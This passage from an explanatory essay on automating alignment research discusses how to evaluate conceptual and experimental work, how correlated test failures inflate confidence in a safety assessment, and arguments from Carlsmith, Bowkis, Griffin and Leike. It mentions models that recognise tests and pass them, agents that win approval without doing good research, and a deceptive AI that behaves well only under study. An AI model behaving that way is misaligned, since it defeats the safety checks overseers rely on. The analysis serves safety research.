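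- In *conceptual research*, they can neither test a claim nor prove it when they need to rely on it, so they have to think and argue about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are typical cases.

This classification is based on the evidence available to the evaluator, largely regardless of how much imagination the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

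Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at evaluating experimental alignment research, as they are with experiments in biology or physics. Alignment researchers have some advantages over scientists in those fields, since they can inspect a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment in hours. He worries most about conceptual work, such as describing how a future system might go wrong or comparing overall strategies, because experts in conceptual fields often disagree for decades.

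TASTE suggests a limit to this optimism. Its proposals were for experimental work, which Carlsmith expects people to evaluate well, but the researchers barely agreed in their first preferences. People may be much better at judging a finished experiment than at deciding beforehand whether it is worth doing. Carlsmith does say that a question like which experiment to try next is fuzzier than a question about a number. A programme of automated experiments may therefore be hard to oversee even if each experiment is fairly easy to oversee.

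### Why sound results can add up to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. They begin by noting that researchers can't safely put a powerful new model into use to find out whether it will do serious harm. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as the model's answers on honesty tests, the behaviour of other models deliberately trained to misbehave, and signals inside the network. Somebody then has to judge how much they can infer about the model from each result.

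The results also have to be combined, which is harder than it looks because they are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model detecting that it is in a test, they could miss it together up to 10% of the time.

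Now suppose that before the tests there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. After it passes all three, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025% if the errors are independent,

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4% if the tests always fail together.

The second figure is almost a hundred times the first, even though the test results and error rates are the same in both cases. An assessor who assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident, even if they judged each test correctly.

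A small shared weakness can have most of this effect. Suppose 5% of dangerous models can recognise all three tests and so pass them, while for the rest the tests fail independently, at a rate that keeps each test's overall miss rate at 10%. A little over 5% of dangerous models would then pass all three, about 50 times the 0.1% that would pass if the tests failed independently for every model.

Comparing the tests two at a time may not reveal the problem either. Each pair could miss 1% of dangerous models, as independence predicts, but it could be the same 1% for every pair. All three tests would then fail together ten times as often as the simple calculation suggests. To measure this overlap directly, researchers would need a large collection of dangerous models, and those they have deliberately trained to misbehave may not resemble the one they are worried about.

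Bowkis and colleagues expect the overlap to be greater when AI agents do the research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots, and the people who review their work also share biases. The agents could also produce far more papers than a human team, which would make the connections between results harder to follow. An assessor could rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever selected them.

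An overall safety assessment has to account for both the relevance of each proxy and the overlap between results. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically unreliable on both. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce convincing work, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some will also be errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested for deception. The mistake is easy to correct, but few reviewers would check file names for clues the model could pick up.

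This argument is strongest as a warning about confidence. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often such assessments would be wrong, or claim that people working alone would avoid these errors. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that show which evidence depends on the same assumption. Drawing such a diagram would at least require an assessor to state which tests would fail together if a model could recognise them.

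### Tasks that are unsafe to verify by trying

In most fields, later experience corrects bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists were wrong about the aether, but the mistake did little harm before better experiments revealed it. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct their mistakes.

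Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but they may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. Developers who want an AI to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback. They can begin with imaginary trades, continue with a small real account, and finally let the AI run a company. A mistake at any stage costs money, and the next version can learn from it.

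Much research on making AI more capable is also hard to judge in advance, but a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score. The corresponding test of an alignment idea would be to build a superintelligent system with it and see whether a catastrophe follows. Any lesser test is indirect. Human reviewers' approval is among the easiest indirect evidence to collect, but an AI can learn to win that approval without doing good research.

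A commenter under Griffin's post was more hopeful, because AI progress has so far been fast but continuous, with small differences between one model and the next. If that continues, researchers can test a method on a system only slightly weaker than the one they are worried about. This is a good reason to release models in small steps. But such tests are less reassuring about an ability that appears only above some level, such as hiding misbehaviour reliably. Griffin treats the question as open, and says the answer depends partly on how much researchers can learn about much more capable models from experiments on today's.

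### The case for optimism

Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic than its title suggests. He argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. Because the model's work would be at human level, experts could still read and understand it.

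Leike also thinks researchers have already made much of the field measurable. PGR measures progress on supervising stronger models. Automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, measure the alignment of models in use. According to Anthropic's audits, Claude models improved substantially between May and November 2025. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but says it agrees with other tests and with users' impressions.

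He acknowledges the weak point. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning. Fable 5 improved by 12 percentage points on TASTE with more reasoning, which is slight evidence that this may be changing, although most of the other models showed no such gain.

If models continue to lack research taste, Leike suggests that developers could train them on examples of good judgement, or let them try many ideas and keep the ones that work, repeating the most interesting experiments several times. The weak-to-strong study supports the second suggestion where a score exists to filter the ideas. Without a score, someone still has to decide which results are interesting, and repeating an experiment does not help if its design was wrong.

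Leike adds that decisions about taste take up only a small fraction of his team's working time. This is a good reason to think AI can save a lot of labour, but a weaker reason to think the risk is low, because a one-hour decision can determine what a team does for the next four months.

Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments can improve people's ability to evaluate everything else. Agents could test oversight methods on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judges don't. In one such experiment, two AIs debate a question, one arguing for the wrong answer, and the researchers see whether the judge reaches the right one. In another, physicists who don't specialize in string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent results in the field that were missing from its training data. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether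 AI assistance helps readers find them.

Testing oversight methods in other fields is probably the most promising way forward, because it turns a vague question about trust into many experiments with measurable results. People must still judge whether a method that works on string theory will also work on a safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that such tests are harder to run in the fields most similar to conceptual alignment research, where experts agree less about what counts as good work. He also warns that a deliberately deceptive AI might behave well in these experiments and badly afterwards.

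### Judgement inside crisp work

A commenter under Leike's essay objected that people can't separate fuzzy judgement from the rest of research and check it on its own. Even code for an experiment involves dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. If copies of one model make all of them, the same slight bias could appear throughout a field, and there would be too many decisions for people to check them all.

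Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much. He agreed that shared errors were a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct the agents when they found a pattern of mistakes. He also said that getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.

He is probably right about most of the decisions, since the colour of a chart rarely changes a conclusion. But people often learn which decisions mattered only after something has gone wrong. How to count blank answers looks as minor as a choice of colour until somebody works out its effect on the result. Reviewers can reduce this problem by having a second team use a different company's model to write the scoring code again from the description of the experiment. If the two versions give different results, at least one decision mattered,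 and reviewers can look for it where the versions differ.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more general test. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the experiment would produce a false-negative rate for reviewers, like those malware analysts publish for their detectors. As with malware detectors, the rate would apply only to errors similar to the planted ones.
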